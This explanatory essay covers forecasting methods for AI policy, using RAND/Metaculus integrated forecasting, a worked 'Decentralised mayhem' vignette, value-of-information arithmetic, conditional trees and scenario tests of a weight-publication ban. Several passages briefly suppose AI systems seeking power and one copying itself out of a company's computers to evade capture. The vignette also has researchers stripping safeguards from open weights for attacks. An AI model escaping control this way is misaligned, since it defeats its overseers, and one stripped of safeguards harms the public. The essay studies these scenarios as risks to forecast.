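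In 2026, researchers at RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus published a fuller procedure, which they call integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

1. The project's managers agree with the people who will use the results on the topic, the aims and the timetable.
2. Experts write scenarios in the usual way and break them down into drivers and signals. They turn the signals into resolvable questions, meaning questions with a date and criteria that settle the answer, and keep those with the highest value of information.
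3. The team arranges the questions on a map that shows which driver each one belongs to and which matter most.
4. Forecasters answer the questions, and analysts feed the odds and the reasons for them back into the scenarios. When an answer contradicts an important assumption, they revise the breakdown.
5. The team briefs policymakers in time for their planning cycle, and then starts again.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) defines a driver as something that directly influences the issue, and a signal as an event or measurement that shows how a driver is changing. If the issue is whether criminals will misuse AI, one driver might be how good freely available models are, and a signal might be their score on a test.

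The method's creators call it exploratory. They support it with reasoning and examples, which can show that a team is able to follow the steps but not that following them improves its decisions. The RAND programme that developed it has closed. RAND's archive lists 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, and 298 scored questions, so outsiders can check the crowd's accuracy but can't tell whether the forecasts changed what any official did.

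fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* mentions a study which found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts from the US intelligence community's own tournament and a similar project. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasts to the techniques that analysts already use, including scenario planning, without replacing any of them. Officials might find it harder to ignore a probability in a report they already read, though nobody seems to have tested this.

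### From a paragraph to three questions

The method can be applied to "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. In late 2027 an American company, OmniAI, publishes the weights of an AI agent that rivals the best closed one. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. OmniAI adds safeguards meant to survive retraining, but by December a research group has removed them without making the model worse. Attackers soon use altered versions against retailers, logistics networks and local governments. By mid-2028 the United States, the EU and China have banned publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

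The first part of this vignette already looks wrong, because it has investment in AI drying up during 2026. The ending could still happen without that, so the forecaster needs a rule for which futures match it. Suppose the rule covers every future in which attacks using open-weight models lead at least two of those three governments to ban publication of the most capable models by the end of 2029. The forecaster gives this class a probability of 10% and writes three questions:

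1. **A strong open model.** Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will a company with its headquarters in the United States publish the weights of a model that scores within five points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on the day of release?
2. **Broken safeguards.** By 31 December 2027, will the UK AI Security Institute report that someone has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model released that year, with a loss of no more than 5% on the institute's performance tests?
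3. **Attacks.** Between 1 January and 30 June 2028, will the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publish an advisory that links ransomware attacks on at least ten local governments to an open-weight model?

A careful writer would also say what happens if the index changes its scoring or the agency closes.

The forecaster then estimates how likely a "yes" is in futures that match the vignette and in futures that don't, and updates the 10% by Bayes' rule:

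| Question | Chance of "yes" if the future matches | Chance if it doesn't | New probability after "yes" | After "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong open model | 50% | 25% | 18% | 7% | 4.5 points |
| Broken safeguards | 95% | 85% | 11% | 4% | 1.8 points |
| Attacks | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% | 8.1 points |

The forecaster expects people to break safeguards in almost any future with open models, so broken safeguards are the weakest sign that the vignette is coming true, even though they are the turning point of its plot. A vignette's most dramatic event may therefore make a poor question. The attacks are the strongest sign because they would be surprising in other futures.

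The forecaster can update the vignette's probability before the attacks happen. At the start, the estimates imply a 9.5% chance of "yes" on the third question. If a good crowd of forecasters raises this to 30% in January 2028, the vignette's probability becomes 0.3 × 53% + 0.7 × 6%, or about 20%. This is the early warning that Scoblic and Tetlock wanted. The calculation assumes that whatever changed the crowd's forecast affects the vignette's probability only by changing the chance of the attacks.

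A forecaster can easily count related signs twice. If all three answers are "yes" and the forecaster treats them as independent, the vignette's probability rises to 71%. That is too high, because a strong open model makes attacks more likely whether or not the future matches the vignette. If it raises the chance of attacks from 5% to 10% in futures that don't match, the correct figure is 55%. A question about something quite different, such as whether governments are drafting a ban, would help more than another about attacks.

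### What an answer is worth

The average changes in the table show how much the forecaster would learn from each answer. For a decision-maker, the value of information is how much better the decision would be, on average, if they knew the answer before deciding.

Suppose a ministry must decide in January 2028 whether to spend £40 million on backup systems for local councils. The systems will prevent £300 million of damage if the future matches the vignette, and none otherwise. If the probability of a match is 10%, the expected saving is £30 million, which is less than the systems cost, so the ministry shouldn't buy them.

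A "yes" on the strong open model changes this. At 18%, the expected saving is about £54.5 million, which is £14.5 million more than the systems cost. The ministry would gain nothing from a "no", because it wasn't going to spend the money anyway. The chance of "yes" is 27.5%, so the value of the answer is

0.275 × £14.5 million = £4 million

The question about safeguards is worth nothing to the ministry because even a "yes" raises the probability only to 11%, which makes the expected saving about £33 million, still less than the cost. The question about attacks would be worth £11.2 million if the answer arrived in time, but it will not arrive until June. The ministry could delay its decision until then, but it would risk damage that the systems would have prevented.

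Even a perfect answer about whether the future will match the vignette would be worth only 0.1 × (£300 million − £40 million), or £26 million, so the ministry should never pay more than that for forecasts that serve this one decision. All these figures depend on guesses about probabilities and damage, but calculating them still helps rank questions, because it quickly shows which ones couldn't change the decision or would be answered too late.

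### Questions that divide people

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, tests a way to find near-term events that would change the minds of people who disagree about the long-term danger from AI. A conditional tree starts with a big question and branches into earlier events that would make a "yes" more or less likely. It is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of one event depends on others.

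The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. Its main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened this question to the public, along with the four earlier questions that the study found most informative. For each of the four, people could forecast the main question twice, once assuming a "yes" to the earlier question and once assuming a "no".

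One of the four questions is whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, will double every two years from 2023 to 2030. Another is whether anyone will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it has been seeking power. That question may stay open until 2050, so it is a poor warning sign for someone who has to act this decade, however informative its answer would be.

An informative question also doesn't necessarily settle a disagreement, because the answer may move both sides in the same direction by the same amount. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a catastrophe 20% and a sceptic gives it 1%. They consider whether an AI will copy itself out of a company's computers by 2028 and evade capture for a month:

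| | Chance of "yes" | Chance of catastrophe after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 67% | 25% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 15% | 0.3% |

Their estimates are 19 points apart now, and either answer would leave them about 10 points apart. This is a good question for them because they expect different answers, and each would be embarrassed to see the other's confirmed. If both expected a "yes" and would raise their estimates by five points on hearing it, the gap would stay at 19 points.

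*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute had earlier brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* explains that the project asked them many conditional questions about the same final outcome and compared which earlier events mattered to each person. Readers of a vignette can make the same comparison using its main events. If two readers disagree about the ending of "Decentralised mayhem" but would revise their forecasts in the same way if the attacks happened, they mostly disagree about whether the attacks will happen.

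### Testing a policy by writing its scenario

A writer can also use a vignette to test a policy proposal, by supposing that a government adopts it and working out what happens next. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends this test as a minimum standard, on the grounds that there is good reason to doubt a proposal if nobody can write a plausible story in which it solves the problem it addresses.

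The project found such a problem in one of its own plans. Its staff wanted a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. They realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, and this changed their real policy priorities too. This is a single, self-reported case, but it shows how writing events in order can expose a missing step.

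The ban in "Decentralised mayhem" makes a good subject for the same test. Suppose the three governments adopt it in January 2027, before the attacks. The writer has to ask what everyone affected would do:

- European public services use open models to protect sensitive data, so they would ask for exemptions.
- Companies that sell closed models would lose their free competitors, so they would lobby for the widest possible ban.
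- A country outside the agreement could attract developers by letting them publish.
- Developers would look for ways under the limit. Earlier in the same scenario, they learn to compress the best models into small ones without losing much performance. A limit on training computation could miss those small models unless the law also covered models derived from larger ones.

Someone reading only a summary of the policy would probably miss the last weakness, because "ban the most powerful open models" sounds complete. The ban would also not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

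The AI Futures Project suggests asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. One reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. The project replied that the question is only a sanity check, and that a plan can rely on a leader acting against their interests if its writer gives a good reason to expect it. Another reader wanted scenarios to state who has the authority to decide, enforce and overrule. This matters for the ban because a law that nobody can enforce in all three places would fail even if every government sincerely supported it.

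Writing the scenario can also show that a slogan has no content or that a policy misses the main danger. The project mentions people who want the United States to "beat China" to AGI but can't say what the country should do with its lead. It also argues that a law making AI companies liable for harm would hardly affect OpenBrain's decision in "AI 2027" about whether to stop using its suspect AI, because stopping would give China the lead. It accepts that such a law might still help in other futures, for instance against criminals who misuse AI. For modest policies like this, it suggests writing the future that seems most likely, adding the policy, and seeing how far the story has to change before the policy makes a difference.

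This kind of test is better at exposing a bad policy than supporting a good one, because a writer who likes a policy can choose events that favour it. The project adds that a policy should work in many other futures. Asking an opponent of the policy to write a second scenario would help counter the writer's bias and test the policy in another future.

### Scenario sets for policymakers

Governments can also use scenario sets that others have written. The Centre for Future Generations built its set between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another. The team treated each as either happening or not, which gave 512 combinations. It threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into ten stories, and revised them with the help of 20 experts, none of whom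 worked directly for an AI company.

The centre decided against giving the scenarios probabilities so that policymakers would take each one seriously. That is defensible, but its choice of stories can still mislead readers about the odds. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. An official who tested the publication ban against this set would find that powerful open models always lead to serious harm, and would miss the ban's drawbacks in futures where they don't. Anyone testing such a policy should first write the missing scenario.

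The UK's Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also leaves out probabilities. Its five scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new, which lets officials add a policy and see what changes. The office says the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so a forecaster can't simply give them weights that add up to 100%. By contrast, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, combined four possible states of the world in 2030 with forecasts from experts and professional forecasters to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk.

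Officials who want odds for the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios could start from its nine factors, which the centre defined fairly precisely. One is that the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations are publicly available. Another is that at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement restricting advanced AI. Adding a deadline and a source would turn both into resolvable questions. A third factor is that researchers know a method that "robustly ensures" AI systems share their developers' goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to check. It fails the clairvoyance test, because even someone who could see the future would have to ask what counts as robust.
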